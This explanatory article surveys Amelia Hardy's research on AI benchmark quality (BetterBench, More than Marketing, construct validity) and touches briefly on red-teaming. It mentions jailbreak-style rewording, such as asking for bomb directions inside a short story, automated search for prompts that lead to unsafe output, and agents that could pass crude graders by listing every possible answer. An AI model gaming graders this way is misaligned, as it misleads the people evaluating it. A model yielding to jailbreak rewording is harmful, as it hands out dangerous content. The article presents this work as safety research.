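# Amelia Hardy on the quality of AI benchmarks and the red-teaming of language models

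## Who is Amelia Hardy, and what problem does her research address?

Amelia F. Hardy is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how people test AI systems. Most people who buy or regulate an AI model cannot judge it by looking inside, so they rely on test results. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers compare those scores to choose one. Governments have begun to use the same tests. As examples, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) cites Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk.

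All of this works only if the tests are good, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that many are not. A Stanford team examined thousands of benchmarks and found that 5% could have serious flaws, according to Stanford's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025). An Oxford-led group reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that many rest on unclear definitions or weak analysis, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* reports. The two results are compatible, since a test can be free of outright errors and still rest on a vague idea of what it measures. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues argue in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) that officials and companies already base high-stakes decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on questionable interpretations of benchmark results.

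### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is one or more datasets and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare models on some task or ability. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from nutrition to US foreign policy, and its metric is the share of right answers. Many benchmarks now test *foundation models*, which are large models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, can summarise a report, hold a conversation or answer a quiz question.

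*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a respected set of science questions, as an example. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but people often use it to support much larger claims about AI reasoning. The problem also affects AI tools other than language models. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of five AI tools in a US hospital. None of the five met the expectations raised by their accuracy against expert-labelled answers.

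A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If they all answer 98 or 99 questions out of 100 correctly, the scores don't show which model is better. Reuel and colleagues point out that some benchmarks have become saturated within months of their release. One response is to build a harder test, such as the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%.

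*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's test items in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Suppose a developer's web crawler collects a forum post containing an exam question and its answer. A model trained on that post may then correctly answer a question it could not otherwise have solved. Reuel and colleagues note that benchmark makers cannot prevent this alone. They can add an identifying marker to their data, but model developers must choose to exclude the marked data from training.

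A benchmark tests every model on the same items. In *red-teaming*, testers instead probe a model in search of harmful or unwanted behaviour so that developers can fix it. Mykel Kochenderfer, the Stanford professor in whose laboratory Hardy has done much of her work, gives an example in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025). A chat agent should explain why striking flint with a knife makes a spark, but it should not give detailed directions for making a bomb. A red-teamer would ask for those directions in many different ways, perhaps as part of a short story, and record which wordings get an answer.

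### Proving that a network is safe

Hardy first worked on AI safety in 2018 and 2019, as an undergraduate in Kochenderfer's group, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. By her own account, she surveyed and implemented algorithms that formally verify properties of deep neural networks, including networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Kochenderfer's earlier research had led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to the pilot.

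*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) is a survey with several authors from Stanford, though Hardy is not one of them. It starts from the question of why anyone would need a proof when they could just test the network. Engineers have traditionally run a network on a large collection of inputs and checked the outputs. But the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, and a network that does well on a large sample can still fail on an input nobody tried.

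Verification checks a claim about a whole region of inputs. The claim has the form *x* ∈ *X* ⇒ *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*, which means that for every input *x* in the set *X*, the network's output *f*(*x*) is in the set *Y*. For a collision-avoidance network, *X* might contain every situation in which another aircraft is near and closing, and *Y* every output except "no manoeuvre needed". Some algorithms work through the network layer by layer, compute the region of outputs that *X* can produce, and check that it lies inside *Y*. Others use optimisation or search to look for a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*.

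All the methods in the survey are *sound*, which means that if an algorithm reports that a property holds, it does. Not all of them are *complete*. To save computing time, some calculate a region larger than the true one, and part of that larger region can fall outside *Y* even when the network satisfies the property. The engineer then gets a false alarm, which for an aircraft is safer than a missed fault.

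It is hard to see how to apply the survey's methods to a chatbot. They require the acceptable outputs to be defined as a geometric set, usually a region with flat faces, and there is no obvious way to draw such a region around "text that is not racist". Kochenderfer calls the two kinds of safety very different, and says that in aviation "we want to avoid metal hitting metal".

### Chatbots and the people who use them

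After finishing her bachelor's degree in September 2019, Hardy spent about a year as a machine learning engineer at Woebot Labs, the company behind a mental-health chatbot. She built models to detect crises, moods and activities in text, and managed the team that labelled the data. From 2020 to 2022 she was part of Stanford's team for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for social chatbots. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team's bot, Chirpy Cardinal, handled thousands of conversations a day and came second out of nine, with an average user rating of 3.58 out of 5.

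*Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021) is about getting people to take the lead in a conversation with a chatbot, and a good part of it concerns measurement. Hardy and her colleagues first had to define initiative, because users do not behave with a social bot as they do with another person. They then chose features that a computer can count, such as the length of a user's reply and the number of noun phrases in it, and showed that these counts correlate with human judgements of initiative. They then used the counts to compare strategies. Frequent, but not excessive, back-channelling worked best, meaning the small signals of attention ("I see", "mm-hm") that a listener gives. Checking an automatic measure against the thing it stands for is a small-scale test of construct validity, though the abstract does not use the term.

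In 2022 Hardy moved to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where she led a team of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers studying how to benchmark dialogue. This work became part of *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with 18 authors. Nearly all benchmarks at the time graded a model's response to a given text, with no human taking part. The researchers asked whether the model that scores best on such a test is also the one that people benefit from most. They set up five tasks and collected 1,015 records of people working with four language models (three versions of GPT-3, and Jurassic-1 from the company AI21 Labs). They evaluated the process, the users' own experience and the users' preferences as well as the final output.

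Hardy is the first-named author of the section on social dialogue. For this task, 189 crowd workers read short social scenarios and chatted about them with a bot. They could stop only after more than ten turns or 250 words. They then marked which of the bot's responses made sense, which were specific to what they had said, and which made them not want to talk to it again.

The paper compares TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions, with Davinci, a version without that training. TextDavinci did better on most measures. Users found 94% of its responses sensible and 37% humanlike, against 89% and 24% for Davinci. Davinci scored higher on specificity, with 92% against 83%. In one example, given the line "I have a cat", TextDavinci produced five variants of "What is your cat's name?", while Davinci's five responses included "What kind of cat?" and the irrelevant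 "This sentence is false."

Yet users were just as inclined to continue talking with Davinci, with both models scoring 91% on that measure. Lee and colleagues suggest that specificity made up for Davinci's other weaknesses. The same data give some reason to doubt this hypothesis, because after a whole conversation, users rated their willingness to talk to the bot again at 4.09 out of 5 for TextDavinci and 3.80 for Davinci.

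Another part of the team ran a quiz with MMLU questions, in which 342 crowd workers answered some questions with a model's help and some without. TextBabbage, a much smaller version of GPT-3, was the worst of the four models at answering nutrition questions by itself, but people did better on those questions with its help than with any other model's. The pool held only six nutrition questions, and the team say that such cases were in the minority. Over the whole quiz, people helped by TextDavinci did best, getting 69% right against 48% to 54% for those using the other models. The study shows that the top scorer on a benchmark is sometimes the wrong choice for a particular use, and that one cannot tell when from the score alone. It does not show that benchmarks are useless for choosing a model. The models are also old, and the team suspect that later ones, tuned for chat, have closed some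 of the gap.

One incident in the study points towards Hardy's later work on safety. During a crossword task, a user asked TextBabbage for the name of a young pigeon, and the model answered with a racial slur. The slur was easy to reproduce with slightly different wordings. Earlier researchers had mostly written prompts to provoke this kind of output, but this user was an ordinary person asking an innocent question.

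### Back to the safety laboratory

Hardy returned to Kochenderfer's laboratory in 2023 and completed a master's degree in December 2024. She led a team working with Airbus to build language-model tools for aviation safety, and contributed to the chapter on responsible AI in Stanford's 2024 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field.

As part of the aviation work, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, including Hardy, built a cockpit assistant in *LeRAAT* (2025) by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4o to a flight simulator. When a warning goes off or the pilot asks a question, the system gathers the flight data, the weather and nearby runways. It also retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's manuals and other aviation documents, then passes everything to the model, which writes a recommendation. The system uses retrieval because language models state false things fluently, and a pilot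 in an emergency has no time to check them.

Three professional pilots tried the system in two simulated emergencies. In one, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the system advised landing anyway because more of the aircraft's systems might fail if the flight went on. All three pilots valued the way it weighed up nearby airports and wanted to speak to it instead of typing. Pilots who followed its advice resolved the situation faster, but Schlichting and colleagues do not treat this as a measure of success, and three pilots are too few for it to be one. They describe the system as a proof of concept and say that a larger quantitative study is under way.

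Hardy's latest known position is Industry Partnerships Director at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to the centre's undated staff page, *Our People*. The page lists her research interest as "constrained decision problems" and Kochenderfer as one of three co-directors. The centre is a university centre for research, education and policy, and is separate from the San Francisco nonprofit with nearly the same name.

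The papers that made Hardy's work more widely known date from 2024, and all are joint work. One comes out of the laboratory's long interest in finding failures. Kochenderfer complains that engineers often run "tons and tons of simulations" before they see a single failure, whether they are testing a collision-avoidance system or a language model, and he wants a more efficient search. In *ASTPrompter* (2024; current version September 2025), Hardy, Liu and colleagues used a search method from autonomous driving and robotics to find text that is likely to occur and that leads a language model to unsafe output. The pigeon question was roughly this kind of failure, except that a user found it by accident.

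The other two papers, which Hardy wrote with Anka Reuel and others, are closer to the work on dialogue. For *More than Marketing*, they interviewed 19 practitioners about whether benchmark scores inform their decisions. A recurring complaint was that benchmark tasks differ from the way people will actually use the model. *BetterBench* grades 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices.

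## How does BetterBench grade AI benchmarks, and what did it find?

BetterBench began when Reuel wanted to build a benchmark and found almost no guidance on how to do it well, apart from a single blog post. She recalled this in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (2025), a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. She and Hardy, its equal lead authors, worked with four colleagues to write such guidance and then graded existing benchmarks against it.

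### Choosing the criteria

Reuel and colleagues began by reviewing the literature, including work on transistors, environmental quality and bioinformatics. Some of the advice from these fields applies directly to AI benchmarks. Bioinformaticians warn against using the method under test to produce the reference answers, because this makes the method look better than it is. Peter Chapman, who reviewed environmental benchmarks, argued that they should never be the basis of a final decision and that a misleading benchmark is the worst case.

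The team then interviewed more than 20 people from five groups: benchmark developers, model developers, model users, AI researchers, and regulators and standard-setters. The interviews had no fixed script, but in each one the team showed the interviewee the criteria and asked for comments. Based on this work, the team divided a benchmark's life cycle into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement.

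They kept a criterion only if the benchmark's developer controls it and if the authors and interviewees agreed that it was good practice. This rule excluded some important matters. For example, a developer can use fixed questions or generate fresh ones. Fresh questions help against contamination but make results harder to compare, so the right choice depends on the purpose, and BetterBench has no criterion for it. It has none for retirement either, since nobody can judge how well a team retires a benchmark that is still in use. The 46 criteria cover the other four stages:

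- Design (14 criteria). Do the developers define the ability they want to test? Did experts in the subject take part? Do the developers report how well humans do on the test, and how well random guessing does?
- Implementation (11 criteria). Is the evaluation code public? Is there a script that reproduces the published results? Do the data files carry a marker to guard against contamination?
- Documentation (18 criteria). Do the developers discuss the benchmark's limitations, describe where the data came from and specify a licence?
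- Maintenance (3 criteria). Have the developers checked within the last year that the code still works? Do they respond when users report faults? Do they name a contact person?

### From criteria to a score

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it, and 0 for doing none of these. On the human performance criterion, for example, developers who state the figure and explain how they measured it earn 15 points, and those who only state it earn 10. If humans cannot do the task at all, BetterBench leaves the criterion out of the average.

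Some criteria rely on rough proxies. To see whether developers respond to users, the graders look at GitHub, where most developers share their code and users can report faults. They give full marks to developers who deal with every report within three months and to those who have no open reports. Reuel and colleagues admit in a footnote that having no open reports may only mean that hardly anyone uses the benchmark.

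Three of the authors first scored the same benchmark to find wording they understood differently. Then at least two authors graded each benchmark separately, using only material from its developers, and had to agree on the final score. A third could have settled disagreements but never had to. The paper doesn't report how often the two graders agreed before they discussed a score, even though one of its 46 criteria gives full marks only to developers who report this kind of agreement among the people who label their data.

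The design score is the average over the design criteria. The usability score combines the other three stages, weighting each by the number of its criteria that apply. With the averages for all 24 benchmarks, the sum is:

usability = (11 × 6.2 + 18 × 10.1 + 3 × 9.6) / (11 + 18 + 3) = 278.8 / 32 ≈ 8.7

This matches the published figure. Documentation therefore carries more than half of the weight, and maintenance less than a tenth.

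The sum is only approximate, because criteria that do not apply are dropped separately for each benchmark. The paper is also inconsistent about the reporting of statistical uncertainty, which it puts under implementation in the main text and under documentation in the detailed appendix. The appendix's grouping (10, 19 and 3) would give 8.8. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), the same team's policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 11 implementation criteria and 19 documentation criteria, which brings the total to 47. It seems to count the statistical uncertainty criterion twice.

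A larger discrepancy is in the totals. In the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, Reuel and colleagues give 40 best practices and 25 benchmarks. The full text, the policy brief and the project's website all give 46 and 24, so these are the figures to use. The most likely explanation for the 40 is that the abstract describes an earlier version, though the twenty-fifth benchmark remains unexplained. The checklist at the end of the paper also has 40 items, and the six missing ones all concern the dataset, including how the developers cleaned it and how well it represents the population or subject it is meant to cover.

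### What the 24 benchmarks scored

The team prioritized widely used benchmarks, so the results describe well-known tests rather than a random sample. Sixteen of the benchmarks are for foundation models, including MMLU, HumanEval (which tests code-writing) and TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods). The other eight include MedMNIST v2, a set of medical images, and SafeBench, which tests self-driving vehicles.

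| Average score of | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| The 16 for foundation models | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| The 8 others | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

Reuel and colleagues treat an average score of 10 as the threshold for a reasonably good benchmark. The average for design is slightly above it (10.8, or 10.7 in the paper's text), and the average for implementation is well below it. The difference between the two kinds of benchmark is small enough to be due to chance.

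The low implementation score means that published results are often hard to reproduce. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy script for reproducing the published results, 4 had a script for only some of them, and 3 had a script for all of them. If a company runs a benchmark on a model and gets 74% when the developer reported 80%, it can't easily tell without the original script whether the developer used a different prompt, settings or code. Only 3 of the 24 displayed a build status, an automatic indicator of whether the code still runs after the latest change.

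MMLU came last with a weighted average of 5.5, and GPQA got 11.0. The policy brief gives slightly lower figures, 5.0 and 10.9, and labels them usability scores. The paper's figures may also include design, though the paper does not specify this. Developers often report results on both tests without mentioning any difference in quality, and the UK institute's Inspect framework includes both.

MMLU's last-place score mostly reflects what its developers published alongside the questions, such as code, instructions and caveats. It does not show that MMLU's questions are worse than those of the other 23 benchmarks.

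Design and usability scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.693 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The correlation is 0.730 for the foundation-model benchmarks alone and 0.477 for the other eight, though the latter could easily be chance with so few cases. The overall pattern is plausibly due to careful teams being careful at every stage. If so, good documentation is a weak sign of good design, but adding documentation to a badly designed test would not fix it.

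### Why a single run is not enough

Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks came with neither repeated runs of the same model nor any other estimate of uncertainty. This matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in the set-up can change its score.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A gets 81 right and model B gets 79, so A ranks first. Each model then takes the test four more times. A's five scores are 81, 77, 79, 78 and 80, averaging 79. B's are 79, 82, 78, 81 and 80, averaging 80. B now ranks first, but this order is also unreliable, because each model's scores vary by 4 points while the averages differ by only 1. If B had scored between 69 and 72 on every run, a similar amount of noise would not have changed the ranking.

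Repeated runs solve only part of the problem, because the 100 questions are a sample of those the developers could have asked. If a model would get 80% of all such questions right, its score on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, this falls to 0.4 points. A ranking based on a gap of one or two points on a short test is therefore little better than chance, unless the developers show otherwise.

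In her 2025 talk, Reuel said that almost all benchmarks fail to separate signal from noise. That claim is stronger than her team's own count, in which 10 of the 24 benchmarks at least partly addressed the problem.

### How much weight can the grades bear?

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in BetterBench. Every criterion counts equally within its stage, although some take far more effort and matter far more than others. For example, naming a contact person earns as many points as reproducing every published result. The scale is also coarse, so a benchmark that barely meets a criterion gets the same 10 points as one that almost fully meets it. Reuel and colleagues argue that four clear categories keep the grading fairly objective. That seems right for questions like whether a licence exists, but less so for whether a discussion of limitations is "comprehensive".

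Equal weights also make the assessment easy to game. A benchmark with a usability score of 5.0 has 160 of the 480 possible points, if all 32 criteria apply. To reach 10, it needs another 160, which it could get by going from zero to full marks on eleven criteria. A team could get most of the way by adding a quick-start guide, a list of required software, code comments, a licence, a contact address and a few similar items, without changing any of the benchmark's questions.

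BetterBench replies that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. This is true, and users would benefit from every item on that list. But people will mostly use the scores to compare benchmarks that each meet some of the criteria, and the reply is less helpful there because a well-packaged benchmark can outscore a more informative one.

The most serious limit is that BetterBench does not judge construct validity. A benchmark of "moral reasoning" could consist of trivia questions about philosophers, and its developers could still earn full marks for defining moral reasoning, explaining how they turned it into questions and consulting a philosopher. Reuel and colleagues answer that judging validity would take experts in each field, and that they offer only a minimum standard. They also warn that a good score is not enough to show that a benchmark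 suits a particular use. Leaving validity to experts is fair, but it makes a low score more informative than a high one, because a low score identifies specific things that are missing while a high score leaves open whether the test is worth running.

### Other ways to check a benchmark

*Measuring what matters*, a later review of 445 language-model benchmarks led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute, examines validity more directly. The reviewers found that roughly half of the benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition, and only about half come with an argument that they measure what they should. They also found that 38% reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams.

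Only 16% of the benchmarks in the Oxford review used statistical tests to compare models. This is not directly comparable to BetterBench's 10 out of 24, because BetterBench also gives credit for repeated runs and other estimates of uncertainty, and it graded a small set of famous tests. Both reviews found that most benchmarks fall short on statistics, and the Oxford review used a much larger sample.

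Neither kind of review is designed to catch questions with wrong answers in the key. The Stanford team that found possible serious flaws in 5% of benchmarks was looking for such errors. A benchmark full of them could still do well on BetterBench, because developers earn credit for documenting how they labelled the data and for checking the automatic grading, and BetterBench's graders don't go through the answers.

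Grading can also go wrong when the answer key is right. The UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Many of these tests search the agent's reply for the correct phrase. The checklist covers whether this search can handle negation and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If the right answer is "Canberra", a crude search would accept "not Canberra" or a list of every city in Australia. BetterBench has one criterion on whether developers have validated their automatic grading, but it does not go into this detail.

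*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks benchmarks by how well they separate models, how far they are from saturation and how widely developers use them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, comes first with 0.684, and the programming test SWE-Bench is ninth with 0.529. The scores depend on models' results, so they can change as models improve. BetterBench's grades mostly stay the same unless a benchmark's developers change something, so a test that every leading model now passes could keep a high grade for years.

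### Advice to governments, and signs of use

Reuel and colleagues make fairly modest recommendations in the policy brief, asking that official guidance say explicitly that benchmarks vary in quality and that developers describe the quality of the ones they rely on. They also want policymakers to add easy improvements, such as code documentation, to their guidance and to encourage research on saturation, contamination and validity.

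An appendix to the paper also suggests that regulators could require a benchmark to meet certain criteria or reach a minimum score before accepting it as proof of compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' warning about what the score can show. A legal threshold would also give developers a much stronger reason to game the assessment. It would be safer to use the criteria as a first filter and then have experts judge whether the benchmark suits the rule in question.

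The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2024 and got some press. In Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence* (2025), Reuel compares benchmark design to the Wild West and explains that weak tests survive because getting a new benchmark to work can take months and a lot of computing power, so developers tend to keep the one they have. MMLU may have stayed so popular despite coming last for usability because its regular users had already set it up, an advantage that a new benchmark with poor code lacks.

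The team also promised a public database that would grow over time. On the BetterBench website, users can sort and filter benchmarks, read the reasons for each score, and request a new assessment if they disagree with one. Developers who want a benchmark listed must fill in the checklist, justifying each item in about a sentence and saying where the evidence is. In September 2026 the front page still described 24 benchmarks, the same number as in 2024, though the database itself may have grown.

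There is limited evidence that developers use the checklist. Reuel said in her talk that benchmark creators had widely adopted it, but she gave no number. In one clear case from outside AI, *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) includes a completed checklist in an appendix. The paper introduces AutoTune, a benchmark for methods that adjust traffic simulations to match real roads. AutoTune's developers answer yes to most of the design items and point to a section of the paper, but they mark human performance as missing and random performance as not applicable.

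At least one of their answers relies on code that they had not yet released. Reuel and colleagues likewise answered yes to having a build status on BetterBench's own checklist because they planned to add one on publication. Under the stricter 15-point scale, developers who mention their evaluation code without providing it get only 5 points. A completed checklist is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a score from outside graders, though readers can use it to see where to look.

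## Do benchmark scores inform decisions, or mainly serve marketing?

For *More than Marketing*, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how they use benchmark scores. The paper came out in December 2024 and appeared at the ACM Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces in 2025. The practitioners used the scores mostly to compare models and to notice when something had gone wrong. Outside academia, though, few trusted a score enough to deploy a model because of it.

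### Nineteen interviews

The interviews took place over Zoom in September 2024, and all the interviewees were in the United States. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included a nurse, a venture capitalist, a chief technology officer and several PhD students. The team found interviewees through professional contacts, posts on LinkedIn and X, and suggestions from earlier interviewees. The team also looked for people who had decided against using benchmarks, but found only a few.

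The interviews were *semi-structured*, meaning the interviewer had a list of questions but could follow up on anything interesting. The questions included what purpose benchmarks served in the person's work and whether they had seen a model do better or worse in practice than on a benchmark.

The team analysed the answers with *grounded theory*, a method for building an explanation from the data when there is no established theory. They picked out 521 passages, mostly single sentences, from 517 pages of transcript and gave each a code, or label, for its theme. They then looked for connections between the codes and revised them as they went. For example, if a developer said they had looked for a bug because a score fell, the passage might get the code for a benchmark influencing a decision, which belongs to a larger category about how people use benchmarks. The final set had 85 codes in 13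 categories.

This is a good way to discover why people trust or ignore a score, but it can't show how common each reason is among the many thousands of people who choose models.

### What people decide with a score

All three groups used benchmarks for comparison, for example to see whether a new version of a model beat the old one. They were more likely to reject a model for a bad score than to accept one for a good score. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist at a company described late nights when scores were worse than expected and the team had to get another version ready before release.

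This asymmetry makes sense. A model that fails basic questions about contract law is unlikely to be much use to a law firm, but one that answers them all correctly might still draft bad contracts, because drafting takes skills the questions don't test.

The groups differed on what a good score means. Researchers counted beating the previous best as success in itself, and one said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use. An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A firm can't decide from those scores alone whether to rely on the models or wait until they reach 95%. It also needs to know how human lawyers score, because the models look very good if lawyers get 60%.

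A senior engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but doesn't show which of two people is healthier. Taken literally, the analogy is harsher than the paper's conclusion. It implies that scores can be used to compare two versions of one model but not models from different companies, which is the comparison most buyers want.

Public benchmarks were least useful where safety was at stake. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to the clinic. The company scientist could not use public safety tests because his employer had its own policy on what counted as safe. Many interviewees were therefore building their own benchmarks. The chief technology officer's company had no suitable benchmark, but it didn't build one because the improvements it cared about were too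 subtle for an automatic test to detect.

### Why people run tests they don't trust

To explain this pattern, Hardy and colleagues use the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which Viswanath Venkatesh and three co-authors proposed in 2003. According to this theory, four things determine whether people take up a new technology:

- Performance expectancy: do they think it will help them do the job?
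- Effort expectancy: do they think it will be easy to use?
- Social influence: do people who matter to them think they should use it?
- Facilitating conditions: do they have the organisational and technical support to use it?

Hardy and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks fail on performance expectancy, at least for people in product and policy, but do well on the other three factors. Venkatesh and his co-authors had found performance expectancy to be the most important of the four. Social influence was strong. One PhD student said that researchers test language models on MMLU and similar benchmarks "because everyone uses them".

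Hardy and colleagues predicted that people would adopt benchmarks only if all four conditions held, yet nearly everyone they spoke to used them. The theory fits this finding only if running a benchmark and relying on its result are separate decisions. Social pressure can then explain why developers publish scores, and low performance expectancy can explain why customers don't base their final choice on them. Hardy and colleagues make this distinction, but it means that the theory mainly provides terms for describing the findings and doesn't test them.

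The claim that benchmarks are easy to use also seems to conflict with BetterBench's finding that published results are often hard to reproduce. Perhaps it is hard to get the same score as the developer even when the benchmark is easy to run.

### How much of it is marketing?

There is little evidence about marketing. The venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda", and Hardy and colleagues point to the scores in launch announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic. But none of the interviewees had a marketing job, and only 3 passages fall under the code closest to marketing, which covers using benchmarks to inform others about one's model.

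The codes for decisions cover more passages. In 10 passages a benchmark result decided something directly, in 14 it influenced a decision, and in 2 it had no influence. One talkative person could account for several passages, and the interviewers had asked about decisions. Still, the counts make it unlikely that scores are only advertising. Only 3 passages concern whether to use a model for a particular purpose, which suggests that most of the decisions were smaller, such as whether to look for a bug or train the model further. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or cancel a launch, because of a benchmark.

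A score can both advertise a model and inform a decision. In her 2025 talk, Reuel said that people use benchmarks to decide which models to try. If a published score gets a model onto a customer's shortlist, it has affected the outcome, even if the customer then runs their own careful tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists marketing alongside procurement guidelines, deployment criteria and policy debates as places where people still rely on fixed benchmarks.

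Scores may also matter more than the interviewees let on. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that people in interviews want to seem competent. Few professionals would tell a Stanford researcher that they picked a model because it was top of a leaderboard, so this bias probably favours the study's conclusion. Records of which models companies tested and then bought would be better evidence. The sample was also small and lopsided, with 16 men, two women and one person whose gender is not given, and three people can't represent all of AI policy. Some quotations are carelessly labelled, including two attributed to an "R4" and an "R8" who are not in the list of interviewees.

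Benchmarks may influence developers even if buyers ignore them. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter (2025) agrees that users will choose a model by their own requirements, but he worries that researchers will neglect whatever is hard to measure, making the available models less useful to everyone.

The interviewees also made a strong case for benchmarks. One academic said his job would be impossible without them, because with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". Another said a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. Speech recognition is the best example. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA funded a standard test, which let researchers check small improvements as they made them instead of waiting for an occasional formal evaluation. The usual metric, word error rate, counts the mistakes in a transcript, which is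 close to what users care about. An interviewee who builds speech recognition models said comparing results on these benchmarks was the only way to know whether a training technique worked.

### What would make scores more useful

Hardy and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers start from a particular group of users and what they will do with the model. Developers should involve experts in the subject, because it is very hard to write a good test of a task without being able to do it. One policy researcher had built a system that let experts change the marking scheme and immediately see the effect on grades. Developers should also report how well humans do, include questions of widely varying difficulty so that the benchmark doesn't saturate quickly, and explain what a score does and doesn't mean.

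They also advise against relying on a single number. The company scientist's team rarely reported one, because an improvement on one measure often came with a loss on another. This frustrated colleagues who wanted one figure to optimise. He replied with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Lee gives a recent example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall figure to choose a model for programming would pick the wrong one.

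Several interviewees kept their test data private to prevent contamination, and Hardy and colleagues endorse this. But outsiders can't inspect a private test, and researchers can't use it as the shared standard they value. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions, and keep the rest secret.

Their last recommendation is human evaluation, in which people try the model and judge the results. Interviewees in all three groups wanted this in addition to benchmarks. One pointed out that it still works when a new kind of model makes the old tests obsolete. Human evaluation was rare at the time. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review that found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

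One reason is cost, since even automatic testing can be expensive. Running HELM, Stanford's large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, on top of the computing time for the others. Paying people to judge the answers would add to this. Academic incentives are another reason. One PhD student complained that conferences reject papers without benchmark results, yet usually reject papers that introduce a new benchmark because they contain no new method.

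### What a GPQA score can support

People can read too much into the results of even a benchmark that does well on BetterBench, as GPQA did. Salaudeen and colleagues propose checking claims about a model in three steps. The first is to decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The second is to state the claim exactly, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports it.

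In the last step they look at five kinds of validity. Besides construct validity, they consider whether the test covers all the relevant cases (content validity), agrees with an established measure (criterion validity), holds up in other settings (external validity), and takes account of what happens when people act on the results (consequential validity).

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that a high score might support:

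- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this, since experts wrote the questions.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across the specialised sciences. This needs more evidence, such as questions in medicine and engineering and some that call for a written answer.
- The model has general graduate-level reasoning ability. GPQA largely fails to support this. Developers would need to test other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles or philosophy, and show that GPQA scores go along with results on real graduate exams.

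In her talk, Reuel applied this to the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The company reported that the model scored 87% on GPQA, under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might conclude that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel was not convinced that GPQA is a good indicator of graduate-level reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings as subjective, and other experts might rate differently. An unsupported claim can also be true. A model with 87% on GPQA may well reason at graduate level, but the developer would need other evidence to show it. Salaudeen and colleagues want governments to require developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare.

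### Equal on an index, unequal at work

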